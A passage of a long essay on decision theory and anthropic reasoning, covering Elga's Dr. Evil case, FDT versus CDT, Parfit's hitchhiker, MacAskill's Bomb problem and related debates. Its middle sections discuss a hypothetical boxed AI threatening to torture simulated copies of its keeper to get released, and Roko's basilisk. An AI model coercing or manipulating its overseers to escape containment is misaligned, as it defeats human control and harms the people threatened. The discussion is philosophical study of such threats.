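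Elga isn't entirely comfortable with his conclusion, because it means the fate of the Earth might depend on a "brain race". If indifference is right, Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling the battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, all in the same state as his own and all due for torture if they ever surrendered. When the message came, he would conclude that he was probably one of those brains and refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains that it would torture for not surrendering, and he could respond with millions of his own.

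### Are the odds even?

Elga supports the even split with a story about a man called Al. After Al falls asleep, researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. They duplicate him however it lands, and both men wake in indistinguishable states. Let a be Al's credence that he is Al, and d his credence that he is the duplicate. The coin has no bearing on the duplication, so he should divide his credence like this:

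| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| He is Al | 0.1a | 0.9a |
| He is the duplicate | 0.1d | 0.9d |

Now suppose he learns that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. Elga argues that his credence in heads should stay at 10%. That means

0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9d) = 0.1

which is true only if a = d.

To show that Al's confidence in heads should stay at 10%, Elga changes the story so that only one man wakes. After heads, the researchers wake Al and put the duplicate into a coma, and after tails they do the reverse. Whoever wakes knows exactly what Al learned in the first version. But Al knew in advance that somebody would wake in this state however the coin landed, so Elga thinks he learns nothing about the coin by waking. If he trusted his memories of being Al, he would wake relieved and sure of heads, and so would the duplicate after tails.

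Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022) object that this reasoning is circular, because Elga's claim about the coma case is justified only for someone who already accepts indifference. For example, a man who considers himself three times as likely to be Al as to be the duplicate has a = 0.75 and d = 0.25 in the formula, so on waking his credence in heads is 0.075 / 0.3, or 25%. He has no reason to accept Elga's 10% unless he first gives up his view about who he is. Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, argues that Elga relies on the same kind of reasoning that misleads people in a famous game show problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing door from the other two, and the contestant can stay or switch. Many people see no reason to switch, although switching wins two times out of three.

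Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, also attacks the coma step, but his main complaint is that Elga confuses risk with uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk because she has good reason to give each slot a particular probability, while someone wondering whether there will be a nuclear attack this century has no such basis and so faces uncertainty. Weatherson classes Al's question about who he is as a case of uncertainty.

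Weatherson gives the example of Mack, who bets on a race with six horses by rolling a fair die. Jane knows this but knows nothing about the horses. At first, she gives the die a one-in-six chance of having landed on 2. Then she hears Mack celebrating a win, so she knows that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won. Her precise probability for the die is now tied to a question about horses that she can't answer. Weatherson thinks the same thing happens to Al's probability for the coin when he wakes. Even if Al has no reason to raise or lower his 10%, that doesn't give him a reason to keep it.

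Weatherson would let Dr. Evil treat the two possibilities alike without giving each a credence of exactly one half. He could have the same range of credences, such as 0.2 to 0.8, for being Dup and for being Dr. Evil. With losses of 50 and 20, surrendering is better if his credence in being Dup is above 2/7, or about 0.29. If his range is 0.4 to 0.6, he should still surrender, but a range of 0.2 to 0.8 includes values on both sides of 2/7, so there is no clear answer. Weatherson's view may therefore mean that Dr. Evil doesn't have to surrender, but it doesn't give him a good argument for launching the bomb.

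Indifference can also conflict with known chances when there might be infinitely many duplicates. In one of Weatherson's cases, Dr. Evil rolls a fair die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on 6. Otherwise, he lets Odysseus go for now, makes two duplicates of him as he was on entering the room, and rolls again for both. If that roll isn't a 6, he makes two duplicates of each, and so on. The die gives Odysseus a one-in-six chance of torture. But if he counts everyone who might be him, more than half are always tortured: one out of one, two out of three, four out of seven, and so on. If the die never lands on 6, Dr. Evil tortures everybody. The chance of that is zero, but the possibility of an infinite series is enough to create the conflict.

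Weatherson admits that such paradoxes aren't a conclusive argument, and none of them arises when there is exactly one duplicate. An even split is still the natural guess in that case, as it was for the traveller who might be in Oslo or Lima. A threatener doesn't need the split to be exactly even. Even if Dr. Evil could be nine times as confident that he is himself as that he is any one duplicate, the Force could bring him back to even odds by making nine duplicates.

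### The AI in the box

In 2010, Armstrong posted a similar case on LessWrong in which an artificial intelligence makes the threat. The AI runs on an isolated computer and can communicate only through a text terminal. Its keeper, Dave, can release it by pressing a button, but it has failed to persuade him to do so. In the opening of the post, which *AI Box Experiments* reprints, the AI makes a last attempt as Dave is leaving. It threatens to create several million perfect conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. It then adds that the copies will start in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago, and that it will torture only those who decide not to release it. Finally, it asks how certain he is that he is outside the box.

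If there are a million copies, indifference gives Dave about a one-in-a-million chance of being the real keeper. A copy's button isn't connected to anything, but a copy who presses it escapes torture. Suppose the real Dave would lose 20 if the AI got out. A selfish Dave then expects to lose almost 50 if he refuses and about 0.00002 if he presses. If the real Dave and all the copies reason this way, the real Dave also presses and the AI gets out.

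An unselfish Dave has much less reason to press. If each of eight billion people loses 20 from the release, the total loss is 160 billion, compared with 50 million for torturing a million copies. He should refuse even if he is sure that the AI will carry out its threat. The two losses would be equal only if the AI had 3.2 billion copies to torture. So a keeper's uncertainty about which copy he is makes the threat effective mainly if he puts himself first.

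Some readers doubted that an AI could reconstruct someone's mind from a few typed conversations, or that a computer weak enough to keep in a box could simulate millions of people. Others thought Dave should switch the AI off before the torture got far. Dai pointed out that the AI could get around this by simulating Dave's choice first and, depending on the result, torturing the copies before the real Dave decides. Pressing the reset button would then be too late to help them, just as the player in Newcomb's problem chooses after the contents of the box are settled. What Dave would choose still matters because the AI has already acted on its simulation of that choice.

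### Refusing as a policy

Yudkowsky replied that he would never be in this situation, because he always presses the reset button in situations like it. He meant that any AI able to simulate him would know that he refuses, and would see no point in making the threat or carrying it out. This is an argument for a policy of refusing rather than for a single refusal, and it applies to Dr. Evil too. If the Force knew that Dr. Evil and any duplicate would refuse, it would have no reason to make Dup.

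But the copies share the policy. If an AI makes the threat anyway, every simulated copy of the keeper also refuses, and the AI tortures them all. A copy can't take comfort in thinking he is probably the original, because the copies so outnumber the original that he almost certainly isn't. So a keeper who adopts the policy agrees to choose his own torture if he turns out to be a simulated copy.

The simulated keeper's reason for refusing differs from the reason for accepting in the numbered rooms. The copy in room 1 directly spares nine others by accepting, whereas a simulated keeper's refusal doesn't reduce the suffering of any other copy in the machine. His policy of refusing keeps the AI in its box and discourages threats, but he may find it hard to see why he should stick to it once an AI has threatened him anyway.

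The policy also needs a way to tell threats from ordinary bargains. Yudkowsky said that he ignores blackmail but accepts trades that benefit both sides, and admitted that he didn't know how to derive this rule. Suppose an AI is already torturing a billion people and offers to stop in exchange for something. If it started the torture in order to make this offer, one should refuse. If it tortures people because it enjoys doing so, stopping is a real concession, and both sides could gain from the trade. But the AI might have made itself enjoy torture long ago so that it could later bargain over stopping.

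Dai suggested comparing each offer with what would happen if the two sides ignored each other. An offer that leaves the victim worse off than that would count as a threat. Another participant replied that doing nothing feels like a natural baseline to humans but has no special place in decision theory. Dai also worried that an AI that cares about people has more to lose than one that doesn't. In a negotiation where both sides hold hostages, he would expect the side holding a hundred to do better than the side holding one.

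### When deterrence is worth the cost

Whether to refuse depends on how much a reputation for refusing cuts down on threats. Suppose that refusers receive a threat with probability r and yielders receive one with probability y. Let T be the cost of the torture and C the cost of yielding, and assume the worst case, in which threateners always punish a refusal. A policy of refusing has an expected loss of rT, and a policy of yielding has an expected loss of yC. Refusing is better when

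rT < yC

With T = 50 and C = 20, the results for three levels of deterrence are:

| Refusers threatened (r) | Yielders threatened (y) | Loss from refusing | Loss from yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 12 |
| 0.24 | 0.6 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 30 | 12 |

In the first row, refusing is clearly better even though it sometimes leads to torture. In the last row, threateners ignore what kind of person they are dealing with, so refusing adds suffering and prevents nothing. Yudkowsky's reply covers only the ideal case where r is zero.

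A threatener who would leave a known refuser alone can still mistake her for someone who yields. Suppose that he forecasts her policy correctly with probability a, and threatens her only if he expects her to give in. Refusers then receive threats in proportion to 1 − a and yielders in proportion to a, so refusing is better when (1 − a)T < aC, or

a > T / (T + C)

With losses of 50 and 20, he has to be right more than 71% of the time, far more often than in Newcomb's problem, where 50.05% was enough to favour taking one box.

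The condition becomes stricter still if the agent counts every copy's suffering and the threatener makes many copies. If he tortures a million of them and she loses only 20 by yielding, refusing is better only if his forecasts are right more than 99.99996% of the time. A threatener can put more pressure on a compassionate agent by threatening more copies, and even very rare forecasting mistakes make refusing a bad policy. The million copies don't have this effect on Dave, if he is unselfish, because his yielding would do so much more harm to the rest of the world.

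The threatener also doesn't have to use exact copies. As one reader pointed out to Yudkowsky, an AI could threaten to simulate vast numbers of people very like him who don't press the reset button. This threat wouldn't give him any reason to think he was in the box, because he does press the button, but it could give him a reason to yield if he cared what happened to them.

### Threateners who commit first

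A threatener might also make r equal to y on purpose, by committing in advance to threaten everyone and to punish every refusal. On this view, whoever commits first wins. Against someone who will threaten her whether or not she would yield, and will punish her if she refuses, the agent loses 50 by refusing and only 20 by yielding, so she may be tempted to make an exception and yield to him.

The first row of the table shows the problem with the exception. Suppose r is 0.05 because 5% of agents meet a threatener who has committed unconditionally, and y is 0.6 because another 55% would meet one who threatens only people he expects to yield. An agent who refuses everybody loses 2.5 on average. If she yields only to the unconditional threateners, she loses 0.05 × 20 = 1, as long as the others don't commit unconditionally too. But they have every reason to do so if they can foresee her exception.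 She then faces a 60% chance of a threat, yields every time, and loses 12 on average.

A policy of refusing deters a threatener who would commit himself only because he expects people like her to give in to commitments, since it removes his reason to do so. It has no deterrent effect on one who would commit himself anyway, perhaps because he enjoys torture or never thought about her at all. She may not be able to tell these two threateners apart, in which case she has to choose one policy for both, and at the rates above she should refuse.

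Dai also asked why an agent would check whether a threatener has made a commitment. The commitment puts pressure on her only if she believes in it, and she would be better off if the threatener could not commit. Someone answered that the AI may also have committed to punish anyone who refuses to look at its code. Dai then asked how she would have come to believe in that second commitment without looking at the code.

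The best-known threat of this kind is "Roko's basilisk", proposed in 2010 by a LessWrong user called Roko. According to *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, a blog essay, Roko argued that a benevolent future AI might torture copies of people who had known about the threat but hadn't given all their money to help build it. Yudkowsky banned the subject from LessWrong for about five years, partly because he feared that even a mistaken version could harm someone. The argument assumes that the AI could recreate people who may have died long before, and that they should care about these copies as they care about themselves. The first assumption is highly speculative, and the second is at least open to dispute. The argument also assumes that the AI would gain something from the torture, which is false for anyone who won't give in. The AI can no longer change what she donated, and it had no reason to commit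 itself to torturing her copies if the threat would never have influenced her. As the essay notes, a person can accept all the other premises and still resolve not to let the basilisk affect her choices. Turchin writes in *Back to the Future*, a paper on using copies to relieve suffering, that he knows of nobody who has given in to it.

### Copies who suffer whatever they answer

One reader of Armstrong's post proposed a nastier version. The AI tells its keeper that unless he releases it, it will simulate several million people having this same conversation and torture them all, whether they answer yes or no. A simulated person can no longer save himself by agreeing, but there is still an evidential argument for agreeing. Suppose someone in this conversation doesn't know whether he is the keeper or a simulation. If he says no, he can be sure that the real keeper said no, because either he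 is the real keeper or he exists only because the real keeper refused. He is then almost certainly a simulation awaiting torture. If he says yes, he may be the real keeper, in which case there are no simulations.

The reader thought this made the threat much more serious, because the AI would no longer need to know anything about its keeper's brain. The simulated people could be strangers, or even members of an imaginary species. But if they are strangers, the keeper's answer doesn't affect which of them he is. Saying yes only gives him better news about where he is, as pressing the red button did for the woman. If he is real, he faces an ordinary threat to several million hostages, and if he is simulated, his answer does nothing.

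If the simulations are exact copies, the keeper's answer matters more. They all answer alike, so the AI never makes them if his policy is to say yes, and makes and tortures them all if his policy is to say no. Someone who adds up losses gets the same totals as in Armstrong's original case. A selfish keeper is in a similar position to before, because he is almost certain to be a tortured copy if he says no and certain to be the keeper if he says yes.

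The best defence is therefore still to be known as someone who refuses, and the formula for r and y still applies. But a copy's refusal is a little harder to describe. In Armstrong's case, the copy could have saved himself by pressing the button and chose not to. Here, no answer would save him once he exists, and he exists only because the real keeper also refused and the AI carried out its threat anyway.

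### Copies with a reward

Another participant in the discussion proposed that the keeper respond with a promise of his own copies. If he ever builds a friendly superintelligence, he will have it simulate enormous numbers of people in exactly his situation, and each one who refuses to release the AI will get a surprise party followed by a blissful existence. The AI in the box has perhaps a cubic metre of hardware, while the friendly one could use a good part of a galaxy. A keeper who hears the threat should then conclude that he is much more likely to be a copy awaiting a party than one awaiting torture.

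This is the brain race again, with the difference that Dr. Evil protected himself by threatening his brains with torture and the keeper offers his copies a reward. Suppose that there are m threatened copies, who each lose T if they refuse, and n rewarded ones, who each gain G. If we ignore the tiny chance of being the real keeper, a selfish copy should refuse when

nG > mT

If a million copies each face a loss of 50 and the reward is worth 10, the keeper needs more than five million rewarded copies. If the reward is worth 0.01, he needs more than five billion. If someone gives no weight to pleasure, G is zero and no number is enough. The reader who made the proposal accepted that it doesn't work for people who care far more about preventing torture than about creating bliss.

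The promise has the same weakness as a threat. Once the keeper has refused and built his friendly superintelligence, the danger from the first AI has passed, so spending part of a galaxy on parties won't make anyone safer. He has to be the kind of person who keeps such promises anyway. If the boxed AI can predict that he is, it has less reason to threaten him, because even his selfish copies have a reason to refuse. If it can't predict this and carries out the threat, the million copies suffer exactly as much as they would have without the promise.

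Turchin hopes to use the same method on suffering that has already started. In his scheme, a benevolent superintelligence finds someone whom an evil one is torturing, perhaps in a universe it can never reach, and makes 1,000 copies of her next moment, each without the pain. If she is equally likely to find herself in any of her next moments, she has a 1,000-in-1,001 chance of relief. The benevolent superintelligence repeats this at every step and gradually gives the rescued copies happy lives.

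The scheme assumes that a person continues wherever someone remembers her last moment, even with no physical connection between the two, and that her odds depend only on the number of copies. It also requires benevolent superintelligences to have vastly more computing power than evil ones. Turchin thinks the benevolent ones would need to turn most of the available matter in their universes into computers to rescue everyone. He notes that UDT may give a different answer, because an agent who follows it considers what a whole strategy achieves rather than the odds for one copy. If the agent adds up suffering, the strategy relieves nobody, because the evil superintelligence still tortures the same woman for just as long, and the benevolent one has only created 1,000 others who remember her pain.

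## The objection from short-sighted reasoning

The copy in room 1 can agree with every calculation about policies and still refuse, because she has read the number on her door. If she accepts, she suffers 50 instead of 10, and only the women in other rooms benefit. The policy was an excellent bet for someone who might have been in any of the ten rooms, but she now knows she is in room 1, so following it looks like choosing a known loss.

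This objection often conflates a prediction with a judgement. The prediction is that the woman would refuse, because anyone who had just learned that she was the one to suffer would abandon what she had resolved the night before. The judgement is that she ought to refuse, because refusing best serves what she wants now. Either could be true without the other. For example, people cancel dental appointments they ought to keep. The prediction matters to the woman before she falls asleep, because a policy that her copies won't follow helps nobody. But it gives the copy in room 1 no reason to refuse.

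### Paying when there is nothing left to gain

Derek Parfit's hitchhiker is the standard example of a good policy that an agent abandons after updating on new information. A woman is dying in the desert when a driver stops beside her. He is very good at reading people, and he will take her to the city only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. He can't force her to pay. He drives her to the city, and she must then decide whether to pay.

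A follower of CDT keeps the money, because the rescue is over and paying can't affect it. A follower of EDT also keeps it, because she already knows that she has been rescued and would learn from paying only that she is 1,000 dollars poorer. The driver can usually foresee this, so he usually leaves both of them in the desert. Suppose that he forecasts correctly 99% of the time and that the woman values her life at 1,000,000 dollars (invented figures). The expected value of a policy of paying is 0.99 × 999,000 = 989,010 dollars, and that of refusing is 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 dollars. A follower of UDT therefore pays. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) claim in *Functional Decision Theory* that their theory does better than both CDT and EDT in this case. Under TDT, the answer depends on whether she takes her arrival as given or lets it vary with her output, a question that ike's puzzle also left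 open.

Paying is harder to defend in the counterfactual mugging, the coin problem in which the predictor asks for 100 dollars after heads but would have given the woman 10,000 dollars after tails if it predicted that she would pay after heads. The hitchhiker who pays is alive because she is someone who pays, whereas the woman who hands over 100 dollars never gets anything in return. Her policy would have benefited her only if the coin had landed tails, and she knows it didn't.

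Unselfishness doesn't remove this difficulty. Suppose all the money in the mugging goes to famine relief, which is the only thing the woman cares about. If she updates on heads, she still refuses, because paying would take 100 dollars from famine relief in the only world she thinks exists. The numbered rooms differ because the women who benefit there are as real as she is.

| Case | What following the policy costs her | Who benefits from the policy |
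|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker | 1,000 dollars | Herself, earlier on |
| Numbered rooms | 40 (a loss of 50 instead of 10) | Nine other women who exist |
| Counterfactual mugging | 100 dollars | Herself, had the coin landed the other way |

### Why selfishness matters in the rooms

When the copy reads the number on the door, she learns where she is but nothing new about what will happen to the ten women under either policy. If she still cares about each of them as much as she did before looking, she will make the same choice.

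That holds even if she doesn't care about the copies equally. A commenter on *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* points out that a follower of UDT can value some copies more than others, as long as her observations don't change the weights. Suppose the woman has always cared ten times as much about whoever ends up in room 1 as about each of the others. Accepting then counts as a loss of 500 and refusing as a loss of 190, so she refuses whether or not she updates.

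The theories can disagree when each copy gives her own loss more weight than the others' losses. Suppose she counts her own loss in full and multiplies each other copy's loss by w. Before she looks at the door, her expected weighted loss is 5 + 45w if the policy is to accept and 10 + 90w if it is to refuse, so she favours accepting whatever w is. After she reads "1", she accepts only if w is above the threshold of 4/9 found earlier, so updating changes her decision only if w is below that threshold.

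### Three ways to handle a plan one will want to drop

Economists and philosophers who study choice over time have long known of plans that look good in advance and bad when the moment comes. They distinguish three ways of dealing with them:

- A myopic chooser does what looks best at each moment without asking whether she will stick to it.
- A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want later, treats that as fixed, and plans around it. Ulysses did this when he told his sailors to tie him to the mast before the Sirens began to sing.
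- A resolute chooser picks the best plan and carries it out, even if she would choose differently when starting afresh. The philosopher Edward McClennen is the best-known defender of this approach.

Suppose that all the copies will be selfish and that, before she falls asleep, the woman can buy a device that forces the copy in room 1 to accept. The device costs each copy 2.

If the woman is myopic, she intends the copy in room 1 to accept and sees no need for the device. That copy then reads her door, changes her mind and refuses. If she is sophisticated, she foresees the refusal and would pay up to 5 per copy for the device. If she is resolute, the copy in room 1 accepts without the device, so she saves the money.

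| Way of choosing | Loss in room 1 | Loss in each other room | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sophisticated | 52 | 2 | 7 |
| Resolute | 50 | 0 | 5 |

Resolute choice has the lowest average loss, which is a good reason for the woman to want resolute copies. But the copy in room 1 does best by far if everyone is myopic. If the woman had distrusted her copies, she would have bought the device and left this copy with a loss of 52. The copy can reply that the woman didn't buy it, so a loss of 10 is still open to her.

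UDT resembles resolute choice but also applies to people who never made a plan. A resolute chooser keeps to a plan she made. Suppose a machine copies a woman without warning, so she never had a chance to plan. Under UDT, her copy in room 1 should still do what the best plan would have required.

### The self-torturer

Choosing step by step can also go badly for a single person with no copies and no predictor. *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White 2015) discusses at length Warren Quinn's example of a man who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. The device has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he can try out different settings, and then he must either stay where he is or advance by one. He gets $10,000 for each advance and can never go back.

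He can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings, so each week he seems to be getting 10,000 dollars for no extra pain. Every step is therefore an improvement by his own standards. But he can feel the difference between settings that are far enough apart, and at 1,000 he would be in so much pain that he would gladly return all ten million dollars to be back at 0.

Some theorists blame the self-torturer's preferences, which are circular and would let somebody exploit him. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, accepts Quinn's answer that the question is what the man should do given the preferences he has, which he may not be able to change.

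The usual solution is for him to choose a reasonable stopping point at the start, such as 300, and stop there. It is hard to explain why he shouldn't go on to 301 once he reaches 300. According to White, Quinn answers that a reasonable plan still binds him if he correctly anticipated all the facts when he made it, including what he would later prefer. Michael Bratman answers that it is irrational to abandon a plan when one can foresee regretting doing so. The man can foresee regret because one extra step is likely to lead to many more.

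Quinn's and Bratman's tests give different results in room 1. The woman knew before she fell asleep that one copy would read "1" and want to back out. If she planned for that copy to accept, she had already anticipated everything, so the plan still binds the copy by Quinn's test. But a selfish copy who refuses loses 10 instead of 50 and has nothing to regret, so Bratman's test gives her no reason to follow the plan.

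White objects to both answers because they explain only what is wrong with breaking a plan. A man who never made a plan, and kept taking the money until he reached 1,000, has clearly gone wrong too. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman try to explain his mistake without appealing to plans. They say that he has a vague goal, a life without too much pain, much like the goal of writing a good book. No particular hour of typing is necessary for the book, but somebody who never types won't write it. In the same way, the man's choices can be irrational as a series even if no single choice is. To pursue vague goals at all, people must sometimes be free to turn down the option that looks best at the moment.

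White thinks this is incomplete too. His solution is that the man should follow a plan that would have been reasonable to adopt at the outset, whether or not he adopted it. That sounds a lot like UDT. But White accepts that a man who faced only one choice between two neighbouring settings could reasonably take the higher one and the money. The hypothetical plan matters because the man faces a long series of such choices. The copy in room 1 faces only one, so it isn't clear that White's argument applies to her.

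Portmore starts from two views about the first step. On the "possibilist" view, the man should advance from 0 to 1 because he could then stop at 1, which he prefers to 0. On the "actualist" view, whether he should advance depends on what he would in fact do next, so he shouldn't take the first step if he would then advance every week until he reached 1,000. Given Quinn's other assumptions, including that the man always does what he ought to, the two views imply that he both should and shouldn't advance.

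Portmore rejects both views. He argues that nobody ought to do what they can do only by responding inappropriately to their reasons, and that advancing is sometimes like this. For example, the belief that a daily multivitamin makes people live longer might be true and useful, but a person shouldn't hold it if she could reach it only by mistaking a correlation for a cause. The copy in room 1 might likewise say that she could accept torture only by responding inappropriately to her reasons. A defender of the policy would reply that refusing is the inappropriate response, so the two would still have to settle what her reasons are.

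The case of the self-torturer is a good reason not to trust a decision just because it looks best at the time, but it is a weaker argument for accepting torture in room 1. The self-torturer suffers from his own short-sightedness and wishes he had chosen differently, whereas if the copy in room 1 refuses, the women in the other nine rooms are the ones who wish she had accepted.

### The Bomb problem

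The strongest example against choosing by policy is in MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). The last woman in the universe faces two open boxes and must take one. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it, she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the woman to forecast her choice. The predictor put a bomb in Left if she expected the woman to take Right, and kept Left empty if she expected the woman to take Left. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. In a note, she wrote that she had expected the woman to take Right and had therefore put a bomb in Left. No one will ever predict the woman's behaviour again.

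Under CDT and EDT, she pays 100 dollars and lives, but MacAskill argues that under FDT she takes Left and burns. If her decision function had output "Left", the simulation would have done the same, the box would have been empty, and she would have saved 100 dollars.

MacAskill thinks that any plausible decision theory must respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who knows for certain what each option would bring her should take the one with the highest utility. Expected utility is a tool for dealing with uncertainty, and this woman has none because she can see the bomb.

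Heighn defends taking Left in *The Omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 1*. Heighn argues that a policy of taking Right costs $100 almost every time, while taking Left is free but carries a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of death. Left is therefore the better policy unless the agent values her life at more than 100 trillion trillion dollars. Heighn answers the complaint that the bomb is already in the box by saying that the decision happens at two points, in the agent's head and in the predictor's simulation.

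Another defence, *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, relies on what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. Two systems are subjunctively dependent when they compute the same function. The woman and the simulation of her compute the same function, so her choice can't change while the simulation's stays fixed. Yudkowsky's case for TDT uses the same reasoning.

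The result also depends on what the simulated woman saw, which MacAskill doesn't specify. If she too saw a bomb and a note, the argument for Left works as he describes. If she saw neither, a better policy is to take Left unless a note reveals a bomb. The predictor would then almost always leave the Left box empty, and in the one case in a trillion trillion when the predictor made a mistake, the woman would pay 100 dollars and live. UDT 1.1 and versions of FDT that select whole policies would recommend this policy, so the woman with the bomb in front of her would take Right.

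In the first version, defenders still have to accept that she should take Left and burn. Their arithmetic shows that women with a policy of taking Left do very well on average. Anyone who finds MacAskill's example convincing will reply that the average doesn't settle what this particular woman should do.

Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't settle what to do in room 1, because the copy there still has to decide whose losses count. The principle conflicts with the policy only when that copy is selfish enough for updating to matter. The rooms are also less extreme than Bomb, where the woman is the only person left and her death helps nobody. In that respect, Bomb is a counterfactual mugging with a much greater loss.

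### Success on whose terms?

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which eventually rejected it, and published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In one of his examples, a person can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar and knows that nothing similar will ever happen again. He thinks that she should obviously pay. Under functional decision theory (FDT), she refuses because people who refuse are less likely to face blackmail. Schwarz replies that she is already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is not one of her options. He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

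He also questions the claim that followers of FDT do better. If two people face the same blackmailer, the one who follows CDT pays a dollar and the one who follows FDT is ruined. FDT looks better if the comparison also includes how often each of them faces blackmail. But the result still depends on their surroundings, since somebody might punish people for following FDT.

In another of his examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So if he follows FDT, he has children and is miserable, while a follower of CDT in his position stays childless and has a much better life.

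Heighn replies that people who follow FDT procreate and live, while those who follow CDT never exist, so the comparison is unfair. A reader of Schwarz's essay argued that the story contradicts itself if father and son always decide alike. Each man has children only because, if he chose not to, his father would have done the same and he himself would never have been born. But the chain has to start with someone who had no such reason, and he would have stayed childless. Schwarz answered that he had meant the match between father and son to be imperfect, as with the predictors in his other examples. The story then has no contradiction, and he couldn't see even a statistical sense in which followers of FDT did better.

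A second defence in the same discussion was that a person considering how to answer a blackmailer might be only a hypothetical version of herself, whose answer determines whether the real one ever receives the threat. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical. Fallenstein gave up that certainty in accepting l-zombies.

Schwarz agrees that refusing to give in to blackmail and cooperating with a twin can be useful habits, but he would produce them by changing what people care about. If he wanted to design a successful agent, he would build a follower of CDT who cared what happened to others. This solution is attractive for the rooms, because a copy who cares enough about the other nine accepts in order to spare them and doesn't need an unusual decision theory. It doesn't help in the counterfactual mugging, where there is nobody real to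 care about.

### A leg for a life

In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), Bentham's Bulldog responds to defenders who say that the woman in Bomb benefits from her disposition to take Left. He argues that by the time she acts, she knows exactly what taking Left will bring her, and it won't benefit her at all.

He adds a case in which everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor with 99.9% accuracy forecasts whether a certain man, thirty years after waking, will painfully cut off his own leg for no benefit. The predictor wakes him only if it forecasts that he will. Thirty years after the man wakes, FDT implies that he should cut off his leg, because people with that policy are far more likely to wake. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is crazy, since the man has already been awake for decades.

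This is Parfit's hitchhiker with a longer delay, except that the agent gives up a leg, which nobody receives, instead of paying the driver. Many people who would pay the driver would keep the leg. If so, they may be paying the driver out of gratitude or because they feel they made a promise, and neither is a reason to follow the best policy in general. A defender of FDT has to say that giving up the leg is required in the same way as paying the 1,000 dollars.

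Both critics also argue that FDT is too vague to give advice in most cases. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. This predictor isn't running the player's algorithm, so under FDT the player should apparently take both boxes, even if the forecasts are as reliable as those from a simulation. He also describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two machines compute the same thing if the sign marks a positive number in that country, but different things if it has its usual meaning. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which algorithm a machine is running.

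Bentham's Bulldog imagines playing a prisoner's dilemma against someone whose mind has matched his at every moment before the choice, and who defects. If they run different algorithms, he should defect as well. But if he defects, they seem to run the same algorithm, which is a reason to cooperate. If he cooperates, they seem to run different algorithms again. He is asking what he has most reason to do given all the facts, including those he doesn't know.

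These problems hardly arise in the numbered rooms, where the copies are exact, only one of them acts, and her choice affects the other nine through ordinary causation.

### What to commit to and what to do

One way to reconcile the two sides is to say they are evaluating different things. MacAskill points out that a theory can assess characters, rules or ways of making decisions as well as acts. He also separates a standard of success from a method for achieving it. In chess, the standard is checkmate, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will do badly. She needs working rules, such as not bringing her queen out too early. Similarly, the disposition to pay the driver might be the best one to have even if paying him is the wrong act.

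Some people who like FDT's advice defend it as advice about commitments. They agree that a person who could bind herself before meeting the driver or the blackmailer should do so. Since she doesn't know what she will face, she should make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. From then on she behaves almost exactly like a follower of FDT. She pays the driver out of loyalty to her earlier self, who had good reason to make her into someone who pays, and she doesn't have to claim that paying is rational at that moment.

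This works well for the woman who is about to become ten copies. She should commit herself, and if the commitment takes hold, the copy in room 1 accepts. On this view, it can be rational to become a person who will accept even if accepting is irrational. The approach gives less guidance to a copy who finds that the commitment hasn't taken hold and asks whether to honour it anyway. She may have been wrong not to make herself unable to refuse, but she is able to refuse now. The approach also gives no obvious reason to accept to someone who had no chance to commit herself before the machine copied her, unless a commitment she would have made counts as one she did make. Defenders who say that it does are again claiming that she ought to act on the best policy.

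### Can causal decision theory reach the best policy?

A causal theorist might reach the same choices by revising her beliefs about who she is. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) examine to what extent this works in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* The "ex ante optimal policy" is the one that is best in advance.

In Newcomb's problem, the Predictor may simulate the player to forecast her choice. If the player can't tell whether she is real or simulated, she might give each possibility a probability of one half. If she is simulated, taking one box causes the Predictor to put a million dollars in the real box. If she is real, it costs her 1,000 dollars. Taking one box is then better by

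½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = 499,500 dollars

so she takes one box for purely causal reasons.

Cooper and colleagues ask whether this works when the predictor is unreliable or doesn't run a simulation at all. They use a curve, F, to describe how someone else's behaviour depends on the agent's policy. If she cooperates with probability p, the other person cooperates with probability F(p). Their main result is that if F is differentiable, meaning it has a slope everywhere, there is always a way to assign probabilities to being the other person that makes the best policy acceptable under CDT. A policy is acceptable if, when she expects to follow it, she has no causal reason to depart from it.

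The best policy may not be the only acceptable one. A policy π passes their test when no slight shift towards any action a would improve its expected utility, judged in advance:

∂E[u | π] / ∂π(a) ≤ 0 for every action a

This is like looking for the highest peak by checking that the ground right around you doesn't rise. The highest peak passes this test, but so do lower peaks and the flat bottom of a valley.

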